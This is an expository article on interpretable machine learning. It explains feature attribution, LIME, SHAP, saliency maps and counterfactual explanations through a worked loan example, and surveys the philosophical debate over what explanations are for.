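# The purpose of explanations in interpretable machine learning, and the taxonomies of explanation methods

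## What explanation methods produce

Explainable machine learning is a field of computer science that studies how to make machine-learning models and their outputs understandable to people. It is also called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI (XAI), and writers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. The field mainly produces explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model, usually together with one of its outputs, and produce information meant to help someone understand the model or the output. That information may be a list of numbers, a highlighted picture, a sentence, or a second, simpler model. Researchers have built many of these methods but have not agreed on what the person who receives an explanation should be able to do with it.

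A model here is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output, such as the details of a loan application into a score, or the pixels of a photograph into the label "cat". How it does this depends on a set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting with more or less arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusting them so that the outputs move closer to the right answers in a large collection of examples. A neural network is a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which combines the results of the previous layer.

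People call a large trained model a black box because reading its weights explains very little, even though its owner can read every one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and even that had 941 weights. Large language models have billions. Beisbart (2026) notes in his philosophical survey, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, that even computer scientists struggle to understand why an AI application gives a certain output for a given input.

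### From expert systems to trained networks

Explanation was a different problem when people wrote a program's knowledge by hand. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind an infection by applying several hundred if-then rules obtained from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how a doctor could question it. In a sample dialogue, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN then prints what it has already established about the organism (its staining, its shape, its use of oxygen), followed by the rule that needs the missing fact: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing HOW prints the rules MYCIN used to establish an earlier fact. Because MYCIN reasoned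 by applying these rules, printing them in English could be accepted as an explanation.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a long literature review, cites a ranking by doctors of fifteen abilities for medical systems. Explaining decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

But the printed rules left out a good deal. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, describes Clancey's attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The program did not contain that reason, so printing its rules could not reveal it. Clancey concluded that the project had lacked "a crisp characterization of what we expected an explanation to convey". Three decades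 later, researchers made much the same complaint about a very different kind of model.

In the 1980s, a second generation of systems tried to fit explanations to the user's knowledge and goals. Expert systems then lost favour, and little new work appeared from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, a period *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* calls an "Explainability Winter". Interest revived in the mid-2010s with the spread of neural networks. Users, and often developers, could not tell how these systems reached decisions. According to the review, the new systems try to make the inner workings clear, as the first generation did, but they have no hand-written rules to translate and may struggle to produce even the kind of explanation that researchers had found inadequate by the early 1980s.

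In May 2017, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding a four-year programme that gave explainable AI much of its visibility. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that the programme aims to enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The typical end user they describe is an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a system's recommendation.

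The number of publications has risen steeply since then. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) found 4 works in the Web of Science database for the phrase "interpretable machine learning" in 2014 and 960 in 2024. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) used a looser search of the Scopus database, counting papers with both "machine learning" and "interpretable" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 8,097 for 2025. The two searches measure different things, so their counts can't be compared directly, but both show growth accelerating around 2018.

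### A refused loan

A small invented example shows what the methods produce. A lender scores each applicant with the formula

s = 1.0 × income − 1.5 × missed payments + 0.05 × age − 2

where income is in tens of thousands a year, and approves the loan when s is at least 0. One applicant earns 30,000, has missed two payments and is 25 years old. The score is 3 − 3 + 1.25 − 2 = −0.75, and the lender refuses.

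With a model this simple, the formula itself could serve as an explanation. It has four numbers, and anyone can check the decision by hand. But the formula does not single out what counted against this applicant, and two other kinds of explanation are meant to do that.

The first is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. These shares are measured against a reference, so suppose the lender picks a reference applicant who earns 40,000, has missed no payments, is 40 years old and scores 4. The gap between the two applicants' scores is 4.75 points. Because the formula is a weighted sum, each input's share of that gap is the difference in the input multiplied by its weight.

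| Input | Refused applicant | Reference applicant | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 3 | 4 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Age | 25 | 40 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| Score | −0.75 | 4 | | −4.75 |

So the missed payments account for most of the gap, but the numbers depend on the reference applicant. If that applicant had also been 25, age would have contributed nothing, even though the lender's formula would be the same.

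A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the decision. Here, 7,500 more in annual income would have brought the score to exactly 0 and secured the loan. Understanding this explanation requires no knowledge of the formula. It is only one of several true counterfactuals, since one fewer missed payment would also have secured the loan, as would being fifteen years older. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions, give the example of a bank that refused a loan applicant who earned £30,000 but would have approved one who earned £45,000.

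### The same refusal from a neural network

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large neural network, trained on past loans, and the network also refuses this applicant. The network has no single weight for income that anyone could read off. The effect of another 10,000 of income may differ from one applicant to the next and may depend on the missed payments. Explanation methods deal with this in different ways.

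#### LIME

One way is to imitate the network with a simpler model, called a surrogate. Researchers can build a surrogate to match the network everywhere or only near one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds the second kind. In outline, LIME would explain the applicant's refusal by making many altered copies of the application, running each through the network and recording the scores. It would then fit a simple linear formula to the results, counting copies more heavily the more closely they resemble the real application and limiting how many inputs the formula may use. The formula's weights are the explanation. Run on the lender's old formula without that limit, the procedure would recover 1.0, −1.5 and 0.05. On a network it gives an approximation, which can be poor if the network's behaviour bends sharply even close to the case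 being explained.

Ribeiro and colleagues show what such an approximation can reveal. They used a model that sorted messages from internet discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages it had not seen in training. For text, LIME makes the altered copies by deleting words. The explanation of one prediction gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned a quirk of the collection, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

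#### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which extends the table above to models that do more than add up the separate effects of their inputs. In such models, the effect of one input can depend on another, which makes the effects harder to separate. Suppose the network behaves like the old formula but subtracts one more point when an applicant earns less than 35,000 and has missed a payment. The refused applicant now scores −1.75, and it is unclear which input the extra point should be attributed to.

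Start from the reference applicant and change one input at a time. If income changes first, it costs 1 point, and the missed payments then cost 4. If the missed payments change first, they cost 3, and the lower income then costs 2. SHAP settles the matter by averaging over every possible order, which gives −1.5 for income and −3.5 for missed payments, while age stays at −0.75. (The full method does not use a single reference applicant. For the inputs not yet fixed, it averages the model's output over the values they might take.) In general the attribution for input *i* is

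φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with *i*) − f(S) ]

where *M* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over every combination of the other inputs, and *f*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

The rule comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee require that the attributions add up to the output, that absent inputs get nothing, and that an input's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. The rule is attractive because it is the only one that meets all three conditions among explanations that assign each input one number and add them up. For a linear formula with independent inputs, it gives each input its weight times its distance from the average, the same calculation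 as in the table but with averages in place of the reference applicant. The number of combinations to evaluate doubles with each added input, from eight for the loan to more than a billion for thirty inputs, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample.

#### Saliency maps

Saliency maps come from work on images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear score, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. Near any particular image, a linear formula approximates the network's score, and the weights of that formula are the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. The standard training software can compute this gradient in a single backward pass. The map shows pixels with larger gradients as brighter, and the bright areas tend to fall on the object. Although the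 network had not been trained to locate objects, boxes drawn from such maps were entered in a 2013 localisation competition and had an error rate of 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%.

For the lender's original formula, the gradient is just the list of weights, which are 1.5 for missed payments, 1.0 for income and only 0.05 for age. Yet in the attribution table age contributed −0.75, not much less than income. Both results are correct. The gradient measures the effect of one more unit of each input, and a year of age is a small unit compared with 10,000 of income. The attribution measures the effect of the applicant's actual distance from the reference. Someone shown only the gradient could therefore think age matters much less to this lender than someone shown only the attributions would.

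#### Searching for a counterfactual

Counterfactuals carry over to the network as well, by search instead of algebra. Wachter and colleagues hold the network's weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for a version *x′* of the original *x* that makes the quantity

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first term penalises any gap between the network's output and the desired output *y′*, the second penalises distance from the real case, and the program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Much depends on how one measures distance. In the law school example the first measure they tried produced students whose race, which the data record as 0 or 1, had become 0.3 or −0.4. They had to force the variable to one of its two real values. They also recommend a measure that favours changing few inputs over nudging all of them, because a short list of changes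 is easier to understand.

### Who could use which output

The lender can give a local formula from LIME, a set of SHAP values, a list of gradients or a sentence about income. At least three people might ask for an explanation. The applicant may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different answer next year, which are the three aims that Wachter and colleagues set for explanations to the person affected. The lender's engineer may suspect that the network, like the model that relied on "Posting", has learned an accidental pattern in the old loan records. A regulator may want to know whether the lender marks people down for being young. The sentence about 7,500 more income does not mention age, but Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged does not show that the attribute played no part. Which of these outputs, if any, would serve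 each person's purpose?

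## The argument that interpretability has no agreed purpose

In the loan example, the applicant, the engineer and the regulator each need something different from an explanation. Papers that introduce explanation methods often leave open which of these people, if any, a method should help. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made an argument out of a broader version of this problem, and critics of the field still quote it. In outline:

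1. Papers call models interpretable without saying what the word means or why the property matters.
2. When papers do give reasons for wanting interpretability, the reasons differ and sometimes conflict.
3. No single property of a model serves all of those reasons.
4. So the bare claim that a model is interpretable tells a reader very little.

Lipton considered a more charitable reading of the first point, that everyone already agrees what interpretability is but nobody has written it down. He rejected it after comparing papers. Some researchers wanted models that people would trust, and others wanted to discover causes. They disagreed just as much about what an interpretable model looks like. For some, it was a model simple enough to follow. For others, it could be a model nobody could follow, as long as it came with a picture or sentence produced afterwards to explain it. Lipton did not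 count papers, so this part of the argument rests on his reading of the examples he cites.

Lipton does find that the motives all involve wanting something a model's score leaves out. Researchers usually score a model by comparing its outputs with the right answers on examples kept out of training, so anyone who has that score and still asks for an explanation must want something more. Lipton's example is a hiring model, which should pick productive employees but also act ethically and legally. A training procedure can't directly optimise ethics or legality, so people ask for the model's reasons instead.

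### Trust and causality

Lipton lists five motives for interpretability (trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fair decisions) and asks what each would require. Trust is the hardest to define. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, measuring the model's accuracy is enough and an explanation adds nothing. It may instead mean that people feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding has no practical use.

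Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model makes mistakes only where people make them too, nothing is lost by handing over control. If it fails on cases that people find easy, a person should keep supervising it. But comparing the model's errors with people's would show which is true, again without an explanation. Explanations have a clearer purpose in Lipton's example of models that forecast crime so that police can decide where to send officers. Someone might trust such a model to be accurate and still doubt that it accounts for racial bias in its training data, or for how its own forecasts affect which neighbourhoods are over-policed.

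Researchers often inspect a trained model to learn about causes in the world. For example, a simple model might show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. But models are trained only to find associations, and an unobserved third factor may cause both. An explanation can therefore describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the world. Lipton argues that interpretation can at best suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to test by experiment.

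### The asthma rule

Lipton uses "transferability" to mean that a model should keep working when conditions differ from those in its training data. His main example comes from a mid-1990s project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes in detail. The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But another model in the project, a set of readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

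The pattern in the data was real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home, without the care that had kept their death rate low. Testing the model's accuracy on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

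Doctors on the project gave the reason for the pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-person account of the episode, reports that they thought this reason probable and added that asthmatics may also seek help sooner when they have trouble breathing. Lipton's 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds the word "presumably" to its explanation of the pattern.

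The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not find out how many similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive more aggressive treatment and so look safer than they were. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but there the team could correct it by changing one weight.

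Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. The model gives each input its own curve and adds a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843 on the same data. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

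This is strong evidence that a readable model can be useful. The purpose was unusually definite, as people with medical knowledge had to find and remove patterns that would be dangerous in practice. The evidence does not show that the same model serves the other motives. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal, since adding or removing an input could change them, and anyone who took the asthma curve as medical advice would be badly misled.

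In Lipton's other example of transferability, by contrast, borrowers can game an interpretable model. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which does not make them better able to repay. Interpretability did not prevent this and may even have helped borrowers do it.

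### Information, fairness and Lipton's conclusion

Sometimes a model is used to inform a person who makes the decision. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, she cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. Similarly, a diagnostic system might show a doctor past cases that resemble the current one. Those cases could be useful even if they revealed nothing about how the system works, so a model can be informative without being transparent.

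Courts use models to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and accuracy gives little assurance that such a model treats racial groups fairly. Lipton also considers European rules under which people should be able to contest automated decisions. To support this, an explanation has to contain claims that someone could show to be false, and there has to be a way to change the decision if they are. A borrower who is refused a loan can dispute the claim that she missed two payments, but she can do very little with a list of gradients. Lipton found almost no published work on interpretability that addressed contesting decisions.

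The motives can also conflict. A transparent model might win doctors' trust while predicting less well than an opaque one, and patients would be worse off. Explanations designed to satisfy people may hide unfairness. Lipton points to university admissions, where officials have cited "leadership" or "originality" to justify decisions that reflected racial or gender discrimination.

He concludes that a claim about interpretability should specify the sense intended, not that interpretability is meaningless. Researchers who claim that a person can follow the model can show this directly. Those who offer a post-hoc explanation should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. Most of the later complaints about the field are that researchers offer post-hoc explanations without doing this.

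### Incompletely specified problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from much the same observation and try to say when people need an explanation. In their view, people don't need one if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if long study and use have given them good reason to trust the system despite its flaws. Their examples of systems that work without explanations are postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They argue that the need arises when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that those responsible for the system could not write down everything they wanted from it in a form that a program could optimise or a test could check.

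Incompleteness is a gap in how the problem is defined, and unlike uncertainty, it can't be quantified. When a system combines sensor readings to locate a missile, its estimate may be uncertain, but the system can calculate how uncertain, and engineers can reason with that number. Similarly, a lender with few past loans to learn from could attach a margin of error to each score. A margin of error won't help if the problem is incomplete because the lender wants a fair model but has not worked out what fairness means.

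Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five scenarios in which this happens.

| Scenario | What is incomplete | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | A statement of what would count as the knowledge sought | The main features governing how galaxies form |
| Safety | The list of situations in which the system could fail | Sensor readings that would send a self-driving car off the road |
| Ethics | The notion of fairness, or the list of possible biases | A "fair" model for approving loans |
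| Mismatched objectives | The goal given to the system | Controlling cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment |
| Trade-offs between objectives | Knowledge of how much one goal costs in terms of another | Privacy against accurate prediction |

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible, but this purpose is too general to help a researcher much. After seeing the gap, a scientist might design an experiment, a safety engineer might block a particular failure, and a hospital might change how it weighs two goals. Each would need different information. Doshi-Velez and Kim seem to accept this, since they expect the right type of explanation to depend on which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly. Incompleteness seems to create the need for explanations without giving them all the same purpose.

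An incomplete problem specification may not always be what prompts a request for an explanation. Suppose a lender has specified its problem perfectly, including fairness. A refused applicant could still want to know how to get the loan next year, because she lacks information that the lender has.

The account is still useful because it gives researchers something definite to report. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask them to state in each paper how their problem is incomplete. They also note that privacy and fairness researchers have formalized some of their criteria, which allowed rigorous work without needing interpretability. A regulator who only wants to know whether the lender's model marks down young applicants may get a better answer by changing the age on a sample of applications and rerunning them than by using an explanation.

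*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) makes the bolder proposal that all explanations have the same target, the causes at work in the world. But the asthma rule shows why some recipients need to know about the model instead. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the hospital needed to know that the model had this backwards. A correct account of the disease could help doctors recognise the error, but it would not tell them that the model had made it.

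### Methods presented without a purpose

Seven years after Lipton's paper, Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complained that researchers were still presenting explanation methods as if they needed no purpose. They caricature the typical paper as a story in five steps:

1. Machine-learning models are black boxes.
2. People need explanations for the sake of trust, transparency, finding bugs or something similar.
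3. Here are the formulas, the theorems and the software.
4. Here are some nice pictures, which look just as you would expect.
5. On a benchmark we invented, our method explains much better than the others.

A purpose appears in the second step, but the later steps don't depend on it. If the aim were to find bugs, one would expect the paper to include a test of whether developers found more of them. Freiesleben and König demand that a method serve at least one purpose, and that its inventors show, or at least clearly motivate, how it does so. They suggest that researchers who can't think of any situation in which their explanation would help its recipient should throw the method away.

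They also reject the hope that one best method will eventually suit everybody, and their example applies to the loan case. The applicant there would have got the loan if she had been fifteen years older. This counterfactual is useless as advice, because she can't make herself older, but it might be the most important fact available if she wants to contest the decision. A program that searches for counterfactuals should therefore leave age out when the purpose is advice and allow it when the purpose is to contest the decision. Freiesleben and König think counterfactuals offer very little for understanding the model in general.

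Trust is the purpose they criticise most. They think an explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, not persuade them to trust it. They distinguish the actual reasons for a decision from good reasons that someone could offer in its defence, and credit this distinction partly to the philosopher Krishnan. A heat map that highlights what a person would have looked at may be convincing even if the model relied on something else.

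The essay's weakness is its evidence. Freiesleben and König deliberately don't name the papers they have in mind, so readers can't check how common the five-step story is.

### Knowledge for its own sake

One objection is that scientific research does not usually need a stated purpose. Researchers study many things just to understand them, and a method that reveals something about a neural network might prove useful later. Freiesleben and König reply that this would be fine if the field had a widely accepted definition of explainability. Without one, they argue, only a purpose connects the methods to the real world.

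The reply works against only some research. Researchers who claim to have produced knowledge must claim to know something in particular, such as which inputs a model relies on or how some real process generated the data. Once they say what they want to know, they can check whether a method finds it. Freiesleben and König themselves allow that if a method is supposed to estimate some quantity, others can compare its speed and accuracy with those of rival estimators without involving users. "Knowledge" is then a good purpose. The objection fails only when researchers use it to avoid saying what the knowledge is about.

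A deeper version of the objection comes from ethics. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, grants that explanations help secure other goods, such as fairness and accountability, but argues that they also have value in themselves, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He offers separate arguments from participation, knowledge and what he calls actualization. If he is right, the applicant deserves an explanation of her refusal even if she can do nothing with it. But that doesn't make a table of SHAP values an explanation, and the lender would hardly show her more respect by giving her an account that was false or that she couldn't understand. So even on Colaner's view, a method's inventors would still have to say who it helps and what it helps them understand.

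### The complaint in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still make this complaint, and they now have some data. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classed 77% of the papers as proposing new methods and only 11% as containing any formal definition of what the explanations should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

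Yet 76% of the papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical impact, which seems to contradict Freiesleben and König. That figure may overstate how many papers have a clear purpose, because a paper could count as discussing an impact by including only the second step of the five-step story. The 11% figure probably understates it, because a researcher can state a purpose clearly in ordinary words, and Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. The counts fit a field in which most papers name a use for explanations but few turn it into a precise goal. They support this narrower criticism better than the claim that the field has no purpose.

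Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Respondents had varied purposes and could choose several: 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% wanted to increase trust, 53% wanted to debug models, and 9% mentioned compliance with regulations. Their choice of method had less to do with these purposes. The most common reason was ease of implementation or good documentation (53%), followed by popularity (47%). About three-quarters still said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, although people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer the survey.

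One defence of the field is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, ahead of theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that anyone could see deep learning's predictions improving, whereas explainability research has no comparably clear signal of progress. They criticise methods that claim to help some group of users, but exempt research that studies the internals of models mainly for scientific understanding.

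Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper with nearly fifty authors. They find no agreement on who explainable AI is for, what it should achieve or how to measure its success, and they want to replace much of it with procedures for verifying what AI systems do. To assess the field, however, they have to pick a purpose, and they follow DARPA in treating users' trust as the main one and debugging as a secondary benefit. Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents might not accept that ranking, since they valued the two about equally. If trust means confidence in a system's performance, the proposal to verify performance directly is close to Lipton's point about accuracy.

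Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, object that researchers often aim for abstract properties of explanations without asking what the explanations are for. They propose to define an explanation's value as how much it improves a specified decision. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. To value an explanation, one has to state the possible actions, the possible facts about the patient and the value of each outcome. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

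This approach has a very clear purpose, but it may be hard to apply in the cases Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. If people want explanations because they can't fully specify a problem, they may also be unable to put a value on each outcome. Sometimes a narrower question is enough. The pneumonia team could not list everything they wanted from a model, but they could have tested whether doctors spotted a dangerous rule.

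Requiring developers to explain a system does not seem to make them think about how it will be used. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which people designed explanations for a healthcare system, and 66% failed to set the explanations in the context of the wider system and its purpose. Some reported the model's accuracy for different groups of patients without telling healthcare staff to take more care with the groups for which it was less accurate. Stricter enforcement of the policy requiring explanations improved this.

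### Whether people want explanations at all

All of this assumes that somebody wants the explanation. Lipton (2017) named *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* after a common justification for building interpretable models. He observed that researchers often cite doctors' demands but seldom ask doctors what those demands are. He thought professional incentives were partly to blame, because careers depended on technical work and conferences were more willing to publish a new algorithm than an examination of its purpose.

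Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, question whether people want explanations in the way researchers assume. Borrowing from psychology, they propose that people decide whether to look at an explanation by judging whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. People often judge these things badly. Someone might keep asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad result, believing that the answer will help them prevent that result, when it is outside their control. Someone else might skip the "limitations" section of a financial plan because reading it would be unpleasant. The proposal is theoretical and includes no new experiment, but it distinguishes whether an explanation serves a purpose from whether people want it.

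Some people do ask for explanations. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), participants solved problems with an AI that made some of the moves, and researchers asked them what they disliked about it. Five participants stressed the need for explanations, and a few participants had begun to suspect that the AI was choosing bad moves on purpose.

People can want an explanation without benefiting from it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested explanations of an AI's recommendations for staff rotas. Participants generally welcomed the explanations, and several said they were more willing to act on the advice because of them. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the recommendations or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they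 were supposed to be judging. If the explanation was meant to help them check the AI's advice, it may have hindered them instead.

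## Whether the concept should be dropped, defined or divided

If researchers can't agree on what interpretability is for, they could drop the concept, define it properly or split it into several. Philosophers have defended each option. A lender that adopted one of them might have to change how it answers a refused applicant who asks why.

### Dropping the concept

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) challenges the common belief that machine learning has a serious black box problem. Her argument has one premise about the meaning of "interpretability" and another about alternatives to it.

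The premise about meaning is that "interpretable", "explicable" and similar words have no precise sense when people apply them to algorithms. Defining an interpretable model as one that people can understand doesn't help much, because it leaves open what they should understand. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, lists candidates such as the output itself, the computation that produced it, and the reasons that would justify it. Krishnan adds that without an account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a technical definition captures it. For example, if a researcher defined interpretability as having fewer than twenty weights, no one could show that the definition was right or wrong.

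Krishnan argues that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, which they could get in other ways. In her view, researchers who speak of an interpretability problem mistake one possible solution for the problem itself, and so overlook the other solutions.

The two premises are independent. Interpretability might be unnecessary for fair lending even if it were perfectly defined, and people might still need some of the things the word refers to even if it stayed vague. Someone who wants to keep the concept therefore has to answer both premises.

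In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) describes the goals that Krishnan proposes to meet by means other than explanation. One is justification, meaning grounds for believing a model's output. Krishnan points to reliabilism, the view that people have good grounds for a belief if a reliable process led to it, even if they can't give reasons. On this view, a lender who didn't know how a model predicted defaults could still rely on it if its predictions had been accurate. To prevent discrimination, she recommends measuring the fairness of outcomes and checking the training data for bias.

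Her remaining goal is to combine a model's output with other evidence, particularly when a person disagrees with the model. She thinks it is enough to know which indicators the person and the model each rely on. If a loan officer and a model reach the same conclusion from different indicators, each supports the other. If they use the same indicators, their agreement suggests that the officer is handling the data well, but it isn't fully independent evidence for the conclusion.

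Buijsman largely accepts the point about discrimination, though he notes that such tests may miss some problems. He is less convinced about justification, because a model that is reliable overall can still fail on unusual cases. Software can flag an unusual application, but it can't show whether the model handled it sensibly or made a gross mistake. Seeing how the model reached its output might show this to somebody who knows enough about lending to judge. Buijsman suspects that whether people catch more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question.

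Krishnan's proposal has more difficulty with disagreements. Suppose the loan officer and the model both use income and missed payments but reach opposite conclusions. Knowing that they used the same indicators doesn't show which of them is wrong. Buijsman observes that when two people disagree like this, they ask each other for reasons. This seems to be the best objection to Krishnan's proposal, but it offers little support for existing explanation methods. A SHAP value measures how much an input contributed to the model's output, but gives no reason why it should contribute that much.

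Krishnan's premises are also in tension. She suggests finding out which indicators a model relies on by testing what features it tracks, which is close to what LIME does. Whether the lender can manage without explanations therefore depends on what counts as an explanation, and she argues that this has no clear answer.

Another difficulty is that people can only tackle a problem directly if they know about it. The pneumonia researchers came across the asthma pattern by reading a model's rules, and a test for racial bias, for example, would not have revealed it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick" partly because interpretability may be like money, a means to many ends. They add that it may also have value in itself.

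Krishnan's conclusion is milder than her title. She allows that scientists may need interpretability to make discoveries and that the public may refuse to accept opaque models, and she writes that the paper makes no "decisive case" for abandoning the concept. She asks people to discuss the ends interpretability is meant to serve directly wherever they can. Grote takes this kind of approach to medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it may undermine two purposes, making sure that models generalise and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. He can then compare explanation methods with other strategies, including reliabilism.

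### Other arguments against explanation

Buijsman also reviews papers that reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Robbins argues that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that those people could write the considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write down rules for making it. Most people can tell a good driver from a bad one, but it is very hard to describe driving as a set of rules, and this kind of difficulty is why researchers turned to machine learning.

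London compares models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have sometimes harmed patients by trusting theories about why a treatment should work. He concludes that people should judge algorithms, like medicines, by their results. But a doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it, for instance because it had helped similar patients. Buijsman thinks that a model used for decisions is more like the doctor than the drug. His reply supports a demand for the model's reasons, but gives less support to a demand to see its inner workings.

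Durán and Jongsma worry about a regress. A heat map may persuade people that they understand a model, but they need grounds for trusting the heat map, and then grounds for trusting whatever supports it. Buijsman answers that some methods correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. A counterfactual, for example, describes a change that alters the output, and anyone with access to the lender's network could confirm this by running the altered application. For an approximation such as LIME's, accuracy is still in question.

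Buijsman stresses that answering these arguments doesn't show that anyone must explain a model. He expects any such obligation to depend on the stakes, and suggests that the case for it may be weaker in credit scoring than in medical diagnosis.

### Defining explanation and interpretation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, respond to the vagueness by borrowing from the philosophy of science, where philosophers have been developing theories of explanation since the 1940s. They divide an explanation into three parts. The explanandum is what someone wants explained, the explanans is what explains it, and a process of explanation links the two. In the loan example, the explanandum is the refusal. The explanans combines the lender's formula with the rule that scores below 0 fail and the applicant's income, age and missed payments. The link is a deduction, because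 these facts together imply a score of −0.75 and therefore a refusal.

What is being explained needs to be specified carefully. Buijsman reports wide agreement among philosophers that an explanation answers a contrastive question, "why this rather than that?" He repeats a story from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*), who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy said he was full. That explained why he threw the food rather than eating it, but his father wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on the plate. Similarly, the applicant may want to know why the lender refused her when it approved a neighbour with the same income. The neighbour would then be a better reference applicant for the attribution table than the one the lender picked.

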